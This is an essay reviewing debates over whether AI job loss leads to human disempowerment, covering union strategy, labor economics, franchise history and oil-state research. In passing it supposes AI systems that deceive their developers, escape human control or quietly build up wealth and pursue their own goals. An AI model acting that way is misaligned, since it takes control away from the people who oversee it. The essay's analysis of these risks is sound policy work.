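Sterri and Skjelbred say the expectation of automation might be enough to start a movement. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some respondents saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, while others saw none. Among those who saw no statement, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to act. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised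 demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points.

At the end, participants could follow a link to sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% of the whole sample had said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of a population would still be a lot of people. A short statement in a survey is also a much weaker push than losing a job. But pessimism about jobs was already common in all three countries and had not produced a mass movement, so expectations alone seem to be a poor substitute for actual job losses.

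### Alliances that do not need a crisis

Others in and around AI safety want an alliance without first making anyone worse off. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want the field to treat protecting meaningful work as part of its job. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a major AI research conference. They call the disruption of people's agency and dignity at work perhaps the greatest immediate risk from AI, and cite Kulveit and colleagues for the claim that replacing human labor could weaken people's control over society.

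Their recommendations are close to the opposite of Sterri and Skjelbred's. They want better unemployment insurance, stronger safety nets, more retraining and a say for unions in AI policy. They see some logic in slowing AI down but expect development to move elsewhere if one country does so. They also want AI companies to disclose their training data and pay the writers and artists whose work is in it.

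Hazra and colleagues respond to the view that AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risks. They use the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which are single events such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative risks, which build up through smaller harms such as the erosion of economic institutions. They think declining shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could polarize societies and eventually lead to catastrophe.

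This answers the objection that a catastrophe has to be sudden, but it does not show that the harms they describe would add up to one. They mention the industrial revolution as an earlier case of economic change destabilizing society, but humanity came through that without losing control of its future. To show that AI would be different, they would need something like the argument from Kulveit and colleagues that institutions would stop needing people. They cite that argument but do not develop it. Some of their recommendations, such as fair payment for artists, would be worth considering even if AI posed no catastrophic risk.

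In spring 2026, Celia Ford argued for a broader movement in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Ford describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Meanwhile, a network of political funds that supports the AI industry claimed to have raised $140 million. Safety advocates can't match that money, so Ford thinks they need people with leverage over companies, including workers, customers and voters. Those people care more about jobs, surveillance and their children than about extinction.

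Ford presents gradual disempowerment and loss of control as "natural extensions of power concentration and job displacement," so on this view the broader campaign would still be about the original danger. Two campaigners quoted in the essay give different reasons for an alliance. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, calls jobs and surveillance "symptoms" of a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, describes other issues as "side roads" that lead to the one he cares about most. Sherman's reason would still apply if the linking argument were false, because it only requires that other issues bring people to the cause.

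There is some evidence that raising job loss would help AI safety campaigners win public support. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published *From catastrophic to concrete*, helped test messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The think tank and its partners argue that campaigns on everyday concerns would create political demand for broader AI rules.

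The petitions in the three-country survey suggest that this demand might not be for the rules safety advocates want. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues based the balanced petition on a statement that promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Most signers were therefore asking for fairer AI progress. A campaign could try to persuade them that the most powerful systems need stricter control, but an appeal about jobs wouldn't do that by itself.

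A different kind of alliance would start inside the AI companies. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* is a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which brought a lot of money and talent into early AI safety research. It suggests unionizing the people who work on AI because they could put pressure on a company that had learned to steer its regulators. The proposal depends on these employees' structural power, which they have as long as their employers need them.

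Several commenters doubted that employees would use that power to make AI safer. One had talked to staff at leading AI companies and thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. Another expected their unions to push for more business, as fossil fuel workers' unions do. A third commenter was more hopeful, arguing that the company gets most of the profit from a risky release while everyone shares the danger. Employees without stock options gain less from taking that risk, the commenter argued, and might lose their jobs as AI progresses. The same commenter added that a union contract with strong job security could make it safer for employees to report dangers, even if the union had no interest in AI risk.

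The same commenter thought unions might come too late. As AI took over more tasks, power would move from labor to capital, and AI companies would probably be the first to replace their own staff. A union might also slow one company down and let a rival without a union overtake it. The commenter instead suggested an international association of AI workers, modeled on the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The association could press for safety without winning a majority vote at any company. It would avoid some of the legal obstacles to forming a union in the United States, but its members would still lose influence once their employers could do without them.

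Two other posts on the forum propose an alliance based on opposition to concentrated power. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that people who fear different harms from AI face the same companies and should join forces against them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for safety advocates to meet people in unions, churches and town halls, and accepts that the two groups' reasons for opposing concentrated power may not fully overlap. Such an alliance could last even if its members disagreed about whether job loss is an early stage of human disempowerment. It might split if a company put its AI under strict control and then used it to replace half its workers, because the unions would have much more to object to than the safety advocates.

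### The case for keeping the concerns apart

Protecting jobs would not prevent a sudden loss of control over AI, which could happen even with full employment. If a country banned companies from replacing people with AI, a company there could still train a superintelligence and lose control of it during testing.

How much this matters depends on where someone thinks the danger comes from. Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, with 16 points from sudden loss of control and 4 from gradual disempowerment. Protecting jobs so well that the gradual danger disappeared would leave a 16% chance. A safety measure that halved the sudden danger and did nothing for workers would leave 12%. If the person instead attributed 16 points to gradual disempowerment and 4 to sudden loss of control, protecting jobs would leave 4% and the safety measure would leave 18%. So two people who agree on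 the overall danger could have good reason to run different campaigns.

Whether job loss is part of the existential risk from AI also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AI holds political power but people keep considerable personal freedom. Many forms of relative disempowerment would fit that description. Someone who used this definition could accept that job loss leads to powerlessness and still not consider it an existential risk.

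One reader of Transformer objected that Ford's essay confuses AI safety with the much broader field of AI governance. In the reader's view, unemployment is a governance problem, and loss of control is not an extension of it because loss of control means an AI acting against the people who oversee it. The reader also rejected the essay's advice to put the most affected people at the center of the movement, arguing that extinction would affect everyone equally.

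The reader is right about sudden loss of control, because no employment law would fix the technical flaw in an AI that deceives its developers. The objection is much weaker against the linking argument, which is about gradual disempowerment. The reader denies that gradual disempowerment grows out of concentrated power but does not say whether it could grow out of job loss. Calling unemployment a governance problem doesn't settle that question, because bad governance could also cause a permanent loss of human control. The label is more useful for deciding who should work on the problem, since an expert on detecting deception in AI systems may have nothing useful to say about unemployment insurance.

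Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI politics, makes the fullest political case for caution in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025). He predicts that arguments over jobs could crowd out other AI issues. People notice when they or their friends lose work, and it affects how they vote. Politicians also have long experience promising to protect jobs. When companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in computing for AI, their executives talked about transforming science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

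Leicht thinks this leaves safety advocates with three options, all of them risky. They could side with workers and others who stand to lose from AI, as some did when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for a California safety bill. This would suit people who want to slow development down, but would make officials who are enthusiastic about technology harder to persuade. They could side with the technologists instead, since many safety advocates also expect AI to bring huge benefits if it goes well. A public backlash over lost jobs might then turn against them too. Or they could stay neutral and offer technical advice to everyone, but politicians may see little reason to work on a proposal that helps neither side. Neutrality would also be fragile, because a few safety groups taking sides could make all the others look partisan.

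By September 2025, Leicht was arguing in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against any mass movement. He thinks one could grow only by drawing on other concerns, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, which would gradually take it over.

His strongest reason is that safety advocates keep having to change what they ask for. A movement built around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be out of date, and members who had marched for that demand might see a new one as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. A joint campaign with labor could track the unemployment rate, but unemployment might fall, and the movement might celebrate, while the most powerful systems became harder to control.

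Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to reject a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He thinks public opposition mattered because it looked spontaneous, and that lawmakers would have dismissed it if a few wealthy safety donors had organized it. This is a reason to be careful about paying for a movement, but a weaker objection to working with unions, which already have their own members and money.

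The danger of partisanship is harder to judge. Another reader of Transformer feared that the essay's approach would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, but thought conservatives might be just as alarmed by a future of permanent dependence on government payments. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found no clear partisan difference through 2025 in how people saw the risk of losing their jobs, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. In the earlier experiment by Battiston and colleagues, however, political statements reduced polarization, because pessimistic messages had more effect on people who began as optimists, and optimistic messages on pessimists. Those participants read statements from an imaginary politician, though, and voters may respond differently once real parties take sides.

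McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the groups that have organized will shape them. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht accepts that some measures need mass support, including large-scale redistribution if many people lose their jobs to AI, and he thinks public anger works well for blocking bad laws. But he wants to keep public attention away from the rules for the most powerful systems, because a badly designed rule could do harm, for example by leading companies to use their best AI only inside their own labs. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took up the safety cause after advocates had approached them. By his account, even the bill's potential supporters defended it only as a way to "send a message."

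The two sides disagree partly about how precise a law has to be. Someone who thinks almost any halt to AI would save lives can accept a clumsy law written by an angry coalition. Leicht thinks the details decide whether a law helps at all, though he recognizes that people who believe disaster is very likely will take whatever progress they can get. Sterri and Skjelbred also hope for sudden public pressure more than Leicht worries about it, because he expects AI's effects on jobs to look normal before they look existential.

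Even Leicht doesn't want to keep labor out entirely. Instead of a mass movement, he recommends small organizations that each speak for a particular group, and he names work as one of the issues they could take up. Such an organization would have to argue from what its members believe, and many workers may see AI as something their employer is doing to them.

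## The labor view that power passes to employers and owners

Many labor researchers would agree with those workers. They argue that the power workers lose goes to employers and shareholders, who were gaining it long before the AI boom because labor law was weak, unions were shrinking and ownership was concentrated. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) describes the rush to adopt AI as a series of "deliberate economic decisions," which other people could have made differently and might still change.

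### Why institutions may matter more than technology

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that works with unions, has long argued that a country's income distribution depends far more on policy than on technology. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, apply this argument to AI. They argue that employers have power over pay because changing jobs is difficult. A worker has to find an opening, rearrange child care and perhaps switch health insurance, so her employer can pay her less than her work is worth to the company. Wages can therefore settle anywhere within a range, and unions, minimum wages and the unemployment rate help determine where. In a fully competitive labor market, a company that underpaid people would lose them, so a fall in one group's wages would have to come from a change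 in the supply of its skills or the demand for them, and technology would be an obvious possible cause.

Bivens and Zipperer think this second picture is the accurate one. They blame slow wage growth since 1979 on the decline of unions, long periods without a rise in the federal minimum wage, and governments that tolerated high unemployment. More than a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The case for tripling union membership*. Unions now represent 10% of all US workers, according to a union leader in Eco-Business' *Give workers a say in AI rollout, says union head*. Most of that decline happened before 2000, so today's AI cannot have caused it. Bivens and Zipperer call technology an "alibi" for the people who supported the policies that caused the decline.

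US output per hour grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than it has recently, and unemployment was lower. Growth in output per hour also sped up in the late 1990s as the internet spread, while unemployment fell and most workers got healthy raises. If technology were to blame, workers should have done worse in these periods, when it advanced faster. Bivens and Zipperer cite estimates by Autor and Salomons that a 1% rise in one industry's productivity cuts employment there by about 0.1% but adds more than that elsewhere through higher spending and cheaper supplies.

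Their comparison between countries is more persuasive. Since 2000, the employment rate of Americans with a high school education but no degree has fallen sharply. The rate for people with comparable education has risen in Germany and Britain, which got much the same technology. Technology alone can't explain the gap, though other differences between the countries may explain part of it.

All this evidence comes from economies in which employers needed more people when demand grew. Bivens and Zipperer illustrate unemployment with a hotel that has rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 book, some of the staff have nothing to do, and the government can get them back to work by boosting spending until the rooms fill up. If machines cleaned the rooms and ran the front desk, filling the rooms would not bring back the jobs. So the institute's case is strong for the past few decades but weak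 for the future that the linking argument starts from, in which AI does most paid work more cheaply than people.

Bivens and Zipperer admit that AI could be the exception. In a May 2026 webinar by the Economic Policy Institute, its economists still put their level of alarm at "pretty low." When asked what to do in their worst case, in which AI does devalue labor, they still focused on which people hold power. They answered that "Ownership has to be redistributed" because the owners would gain while everyone else lost.

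### Losing leverage without losing a job

An employer can get people to work hard by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Technology that makes watching cheaper can therefore lower wages without replacing anyone. Bivens and Zipperer give the example of the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Companies first installed it to check that drivers were resting as safety rules required, but many now use it to avoid paying for time when the cargo isn't moving. The same device could prove how long a driver had waited unpaid at a port. Bivens and Zipperer imagine that the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have kept the box out if someone had invented it in the 1950s. They attribute drivers' weaker position to deregulation and the loss of unions from the 1970s on.

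The truckers complicate the linking argument. Borretti counts them among the workers whose ability to stop the economy protects everyone else, yet they lost pay and bargaining power while the economy still depended on them. This is consistent with his formula, in which workers must coordinate as well as do vital work. But it also means that a country's workers could lose much of their power before AI replaced any of them.

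Mateescu and colleagues are less willing to treat the technology as neutral. They argue that AI companies' plans depend on replacing workers, because investors expect to be repaid from savings on wages. They also say that most corporations have struggled to find good uses for the latest tools, but that Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart have used AI as an excuse to lay off tens of thousands of people. Both claims can be true, because an employer can blame AI for a layoff whether or not AI can do the work. Their report draws on existing research and interviews with 21 experts, so it is better evidence of what people close to these workplaces worry about than of how common the practices are.

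The labor movement's main remedy is collective bargaining. In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published by the Economic Policy Institute on November 30, 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge. The brief is the second in a series produced with two other groups and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main US union federation. Unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. Poydock and Sanders want Congress to make organizing easier by passing the PRO Act, a labor law bill that unions have supported for years.

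A union contract protects only the workers it covers, and about nine in ten US workers have no union. A unionized insurer that agreed to keep its clerks might also lose customers to a rival that replaced its own with AI. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends agreements that cover a whole industry, because high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers. An industry-wide agreement would remove this advantage for domestic rivals but not for foreign ones.

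### The case that workers have leverage now

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, thinks workers are in a better position than most talk about AI suggests. In the TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), Adam Cantwell-Corn gives two reasons: employers have been slow to adopt AI and have not seen the large productivity gains they hoped for, and AI is becoming an election issue. The British government wanted the fastest adoption in the G7, but only one in six UK firms were adopting AI. Seven in ten people in the UK were worried about its economic effects.

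Slow adoption gives workers leverage because employers need their help to make AI useful. Workers know where a process goes wrong, and many already hide their AI use from managers who might give them more to do. Ford rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed, and an executive admitted that the company had given too little attention to their experience. Cantwell-Corn wants workers to ask for higher pay, better jobs or shorter hours in return for their cooperation. A trade unionist in Stockholm told him, "We don't fear new technology, we fear old technology," and he notes that the Nordic countries, where unions are strong, have some of the highest rates of AI adoption.

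This leverage would last only as long as employers needed workers' help, and Cantwell-Corn calls it a window. Workers might also lose it sooner by helping. Mateescu and colleagues warn that companies turn workers' knowledge into training data, then use new definitions of skill to justify lower pay. A claims clerk who teaches software to spot suspicious claims is valuable this year but may not be next year. A union in that position would do better to bargain for lasting rights than for a bonus, and Cantwell-Corn calls for a legal right to shape how employers use AI.

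Public anger could last longer, because people don't need a job to vote. If voters can force governments to restrain AI companies, then votes can replace lost economic leverage, and the linking argument is wrong on that point. But Cantwell-Corn's British examples are protests against data centers and health service contracts with the software company Palantir that "may" be canceled. These examples show that politicians are under pressure, but not yet that they will give way.

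### Whether predictions of job loss weaken workers

Some labor writers complain that predictions of mass job loss help employers. Anne Lutz Fernandez argues in *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype* that executives such as Ford's Jim Farley, who says AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs, frighten people into asking for less. In a MarketWatch survey, almost two thirds of respondents said that during mass layoffs they would take a pay cut to keep their jobs, about 37% would accept a demotion, and 53% would take on more duties for no extra pay. Lutz Fernandez adds that telling workers to learn AI faster than their colleagues turns them into rivals when they most need to act together.

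The complaint is also that people negotiate over less if they believe AI will take the jobs anyway. A union may ask for severance pay and retraining without questioning whether the employer should replace people at all. Mateescu and colleagues accuse policymakers of making this mistake by planning for mass displacement as though it were certain. The AFL-CIO says in its principles on AI that "Harmful AI is not inevitable."

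The MarketWatch figures show that workers would concede a lot if layoffs were widespread, but they don't measure how much forecasts alone make workers concede. Forecasts can also have the opposite effect. In the three-country survey by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI and jobs increased support for government action, and Cantwell-Corn's point about elections depends on people being worried. The same prediction might weaken an employee negotiating alone and strengthen a union campaigning for a new law.

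The complaint also does not show that the predictions are false. But it is a problem for anyone who uses the linking argument to recruit workers, because warning them that they will lose their leverage could make them lose some of it. Campaigners could reduce that risk by giving workers something specific to demand, such as a veto over automation in their next contract.

The far left extends this suspicion to warnings about extinction. In October 2026, Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* claimed that AI executives promote the idea that "AI may kill us" so that their companies will seem "too dangerous to fail" and the public will leave control to experts. The newspaper, published by the communist Spartacist League, argues that bosses use AI to fire as many people as they can and overwork the rest. It says the workers who build and run data centers should use their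 position to win worker and community control of AI, though it acknowledges that these workers' union leaders defend the data center projects. Executives may well benefit from talking about extinction, but that is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. An AI system capable of escaping human control might do so even in a data center run by workers.

### Whether the owners would lose control as well

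If power passes from workers to owners, some humans still hold it, so the result is an oligarchy rather than the disempowerment of humanity. The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states would have less reason to care about citizens whose labor had no value, and predicts that power would pass to capital owners, executives and government officials. But it argues that there is little reason to think these people would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned and pursued goals their owners didn't want.

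There are good economic reasons to expect an oligarchy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because the rich save more and can hire better money managers. This difference in growth matters more when capital earns most of the income. Suppose a small group owns half of all capital. If capital earns 40% of national income, the group receives 20% of national income. If AI raises capital's share to 80%, the group receives 40% without owning a larger share of capital.

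Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would also push owners to hand over decisions to AI, a process that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also describes. This would disempower owners only if competition were strong enough that those who kept supervising their AI fell behind.

Suppose that having people review an AI system's decisions costs 10 cents for every dollar of sales. A company that makes 30 cents of profit before paying for the review would still keep 20 cents, while one that makes 5 cents would lose 5 cents. If the labor view is right that a few powerful companies dominate the economy, many companies will be more like the first. So the more concentrated ownership becomes, the less competition forces owners to give up human review.

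*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that concentration of power and loss of control could occur together if investors find that they earn most by pooling their capital and leaving decisions to a few people or AI agents who care only about returns. Competition between countries may also be harder to escape than competition between companies, since a government can't buy out a rival army. But Kulveit and colleagues also say that AI officials, if controlled, would appeal to governments because they would not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. A ruler with such officials would have more control than any ruler today.

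Owners can also hand over decisions without losing control. Shareholders already leave almost all decisions to managers. In a LessWrong discussion with Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter said they had little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing. They expected AI-run companies to keep returning most of their surplus to shareholders, to spend as they liked. *Paul Christiano machine intelligence and capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people can own machines in a way they cannot own employees, although it considers the objection that an owner's control is imperfect.

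Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. Suppose a hundred owners each tell their AI to expand the business, and the systems buy up farmland for data centers. None of the owners wants food to become scarce, but any who held back alone would fall behind the others. They would have lost control of the overall result, as fishing fleets do when they empty a sea. But they could still agree on a limit or support a law, and a hundred people can make such a deal more easily than eight billion. So owners of obedient AI might not get everything they wanted, but they would still have a lot of power.

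Owners keep their power only if their ownership also lasts. Shares are worth something because courts and police enforce the owner's rights. If AI systems ran the courts and police, owners would depend on those systems or on whoever commanded them. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humanity could live off its capital indefinitely in a competitive AI economy, even if it owned everything at the start. But the entrepreneurs who overtook England's landed aristocracy could own factories. To overtake today's owners in the same way, AI systems would need either the right to own property or practical control of property that belonged to someone else.

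*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how AI systems running human-owned companies might begin to acquire wealth. An owner would not normally let an AI use the company's assets to pursue its own goals. But if the company was doing well, the owner might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of those assets as it wished. Each owner could gain from such a deal while AI systems as a group came to control more and more wealth.

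Redistributing ownership, the Economic Policy Institute's fallback, would make oligarchy less likely but would do less to prevent this. Someone who owned a ten-millionth of an AI company would have little reason to check how it was run. Small owners would therefore also need some way to act together.

Job loss therefore leads more readily to oligarchy than to the disempowerment of humanity. The owners would probably lose control too only if they faced rivals they could not buy out or bargain with, and either failed to direct their AI or let it build up its own wealth. An oligarchy could make that more likely, because fewer people would be able to notice the problem and stop it.

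### Where the two accounts disagree about the future

On both accounts, ordinary people could lose influence while the economy grows, without any AI malfunction. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could erode liberal democracy while working as intended, just by concentrating capital further. Whether the people at the top are still in control may make little difference to a worker whom the government ignores. Stronger unions would make sense on either account, at least while employers still need people.

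The accounts differ on how long unions would help. If the Economic Policy Institute is right, better labor law and low unemployment should let workers keep a good share of the gains even as AI improves. If the linking argument is right, these protections will work for a time and then fail, because employers will no longer need the people they are bargaining with. The Nordic countries could provide a test, since they combine strong unions with rapid adoption of AI. If their workers' share of income fell steeply while their unions and labor laws remained intact, the institute's explanation would be hard to defend.

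That test would not show whether the owners were losing control too, because large profits for shareholders would fit both accounts for many years. A more revealing case would be one in which the shareholders of an AI-run company wanted it to give up a profitable business and could not make it do so.

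## Does people's political power depend on their work?

The argument that people would lose influence if they lost their jobs depends on the claim that employers and governments have served people partly because they needed them. It also depends on the prediction that votes, laws and ownership would not be enough to keep employers and governments serving people they no longer needed. Researchers who were not studying AI have examined both points for decades, mostly by asking why rulers gave ordinary people the vote and why so many oil-rich countries are dictatorships.

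### Votes granted for fear of revolt

In the 19th century, the rich men who ran Britain gave the vote to millions of poorer men, who could then use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this because they feared a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform in 1831 after two decades of riots, said he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The second reform, in 1867, followed a recession and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

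Fear of revolt explains why the rich gave something, but not why they shared the vote instead of just handing out money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's mathematical model, the poor usually have no chance of overthrowing the government, but a war or a slump occasionally gives them one. The rich can buy them off that year, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise of future payments more believable, because a poor majority can then set the taxes itself.

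Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, taxes on the rich could add at most 5, and a successful revolution would leave the family with 13 a year after the damage it caused. The family counts each future year as worth 90% of the year before. With the vote it would get 15 every year and have no reason to revolt. Without the vote it gets the extra 5 now, and later only in years when revolt is possible again. If *q* is the chance of that in any given year, the offer is worth the same as a steady yearly income of

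10 + 5 × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*))

When *q* is 10%, this comes to 10.95. The family would do better by revolting, so the rich have to give it the vote. When *q* is 80%, it comes to 14.1, and the rich can keep power by paying the family. The outcome changes when *q* is about 56%.

In the model, people who can threaten a revolt nearly all the time are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is what happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labor movement. Its rulers created a welfare state and kept control until their defeat in the First World War. Britain and France, by contrast, extended the vote when their unions were "of little importance." This fits badly with the idea that workers won political rights by being organized and useful. Germany also shows that a government can look after people without answering to them. Similarly, South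 Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, when its rulers feared communism, but became a democracy only much later.

Workers did help win the vote in some places. Artisans in Paris forced reluctant politicians to give all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and strikes preceded Sweden's electoral reform of 1909. But rulers had reason to fear revolt as well as strikes, and people without jobs can also revolt. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor pose the greatest threat of revolution when they have little to lose by it, as in a recession. On that view, a wave of layoffs might at first make governments more attentive to the public.

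The earlier model also poses a problem for the linking argument, because it predicts that the rich are more likely to share power when the gap between rich and poor is wider. A wider gap makes it harder for them to prevent a revolt with temporary payments. If AI enriched its owners and made everyone else's work worthless, and nothing else changed, people would have more to gain from a revolt and the owners would have more reason to share power. People would lose the power that comes from the threat of revolt only if AI also made revolt hopeless, as Kulveit and colleagues expect automated policing and surveillance to do. In that case, the job losses that mattered most for democracy would be those of soldiers and police officers.

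The historical evidence for this argument is a comparison of just four countries, though Acemoglu and Robinson test it against rival explanations. One is that the Enlightenment changed rulers' minds. They point out that Rousseau and Paine had readers across Europe by the early 19th century, yet countries extended the vote decades apart, usually after unrest. They accept that changing attitudes mostly explain why British women got the vote. The suffragettes bombed railway stations but never came close to starting a revolution, and women's votes were unlikely to move much money from rich to poor. Rulers may therefore grant rights to people they do not fear if they have little to lose by it.

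### Coal, oil and the power to stop an economy

Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, gives work a much larger role in explaining people's political power. By the late 19th century, industrial countries ran on coal, which traveled from mine to railway to port to factory along a few narrow routes. Workers at the main junctions could cut off a whole region's energy supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries did on average. Miners were also hard to supervise, because they worked in pairs underground and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof.

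Their strikes frightened governments and employers. A wave of them in 1889 persuaded the German Kaiser to support labor reforms. After a massacre of striking miners in Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, hired the labor expert Mackenzie King, later prime minister of Canada. King warned that stopping the mines and railways would paralyze a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war." Mitchell argues that this danger helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and the welfare state.

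Oil gave workers less of this power. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines do much of the work that railways did for coal. Tankers can cross oceans and change destination on the way, so a company can replace oil lost to a strike with supplies from another oilfield. Mitchell adds that after the Second World War, American planners helped Western Europe switch from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

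Oil workers could still find weak points. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipelines to the Mediterranean divided, and posted guards so that no gasoline could leave. After two weeks the company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, and the police trapped them at Fallujah. These workers had about as much structural power as workers can have, but they lost because their opponents were free to use force.

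Mitchell's account doesn't explain the first extensions of the vote, because Parliament passed the British reforms of 1832 and 1867 before the great wave of coal strikes began in the 1880s. It better explains later gains, such as full suffrage and social insurance in the early 20th century. Governments may have first extended the vote because they feared riots, then made further concessions because they feared strikes.

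Western Europe after 1945 offers a partial test. Elections continued and welfare states grew as oil replaced coal, which suggests that democracy there did not depend on coal miners. A defender of Mitchell could reply that railway workers, dockers and power station staff could still stop the economy, so workers lost one source of leverage and kept many others. AI could remove far more of these sources. Computing also resembles oil more than coal, because companies can often move work between data centers. This makes it harder for data center workers to use their position as Workers Vanguard hopes.

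### Governments that do not need their people's taxes

In a rentier state, few people help to produce the oil or other exports that fund the government. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways this could free a government from answering to its people. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can spend generously on its supporters and on public services to quiet demands for democracy. It can also stop independent groups from forming, or create groups that it controls. Oil money also pays for soldiers and police, which Ross treats as a separate effect.

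The idea about taxes comes from English and French history, in which monarchs who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation. It may not apply everywhere. Ross quotes the scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

To test the theory, Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for its income, religion and earlier form of government, among other things. Oil would lower the score by about 1.5 points in a country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995. The effect was larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its score was predicted to fall by 0.93 points with a previous average income of $800, but by only 0.16 points with one of $8,000.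 Exports of food and other crops did not have this negative effect.

The result for crops supports the linking argument, because farming needs far more workers than oil does to produce exports of the same value. The tax results support it less. When Ross accounted for how much each government relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. The effect of taxes on democracy also faded within two or three years. He calls this kind of test crude, but it suggests that most of the harm from oil comes from something other than governments relying less on taxes.

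Oil might not be the cause, since oil-rich countries differ from others in many lasting ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised this objection in 2011. They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, to rule out the influence of fixed differences such as geography, and found no sign that oil harmed democracy. Of the 53 resource-dependent countries whose records they plotted, only 8 seemed less democratic when their resource income was higher, while 19 seemed more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil in his own results stopped being statistically significant when he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics.

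Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and came to a different conclusion. They argue that most of those two centuries are irrelevant because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Andersen and Ross also found harm from oil after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time.

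They also object that Haber and Menaldo's plots of individual countries had no comparison group. If oil-rich countries gained 5 points on a democracy scale while similar countries without oil gained 20, plots of the oil-rich countries alone would show progress, even though oil might have reduced their gain by 15 points.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because the theory is about governments that receive oil money, and most did not receive much of it until the 1970s. But the size of the effect is uncertain. They estimate that about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also say they can't prove that the government takeovers caused the change.

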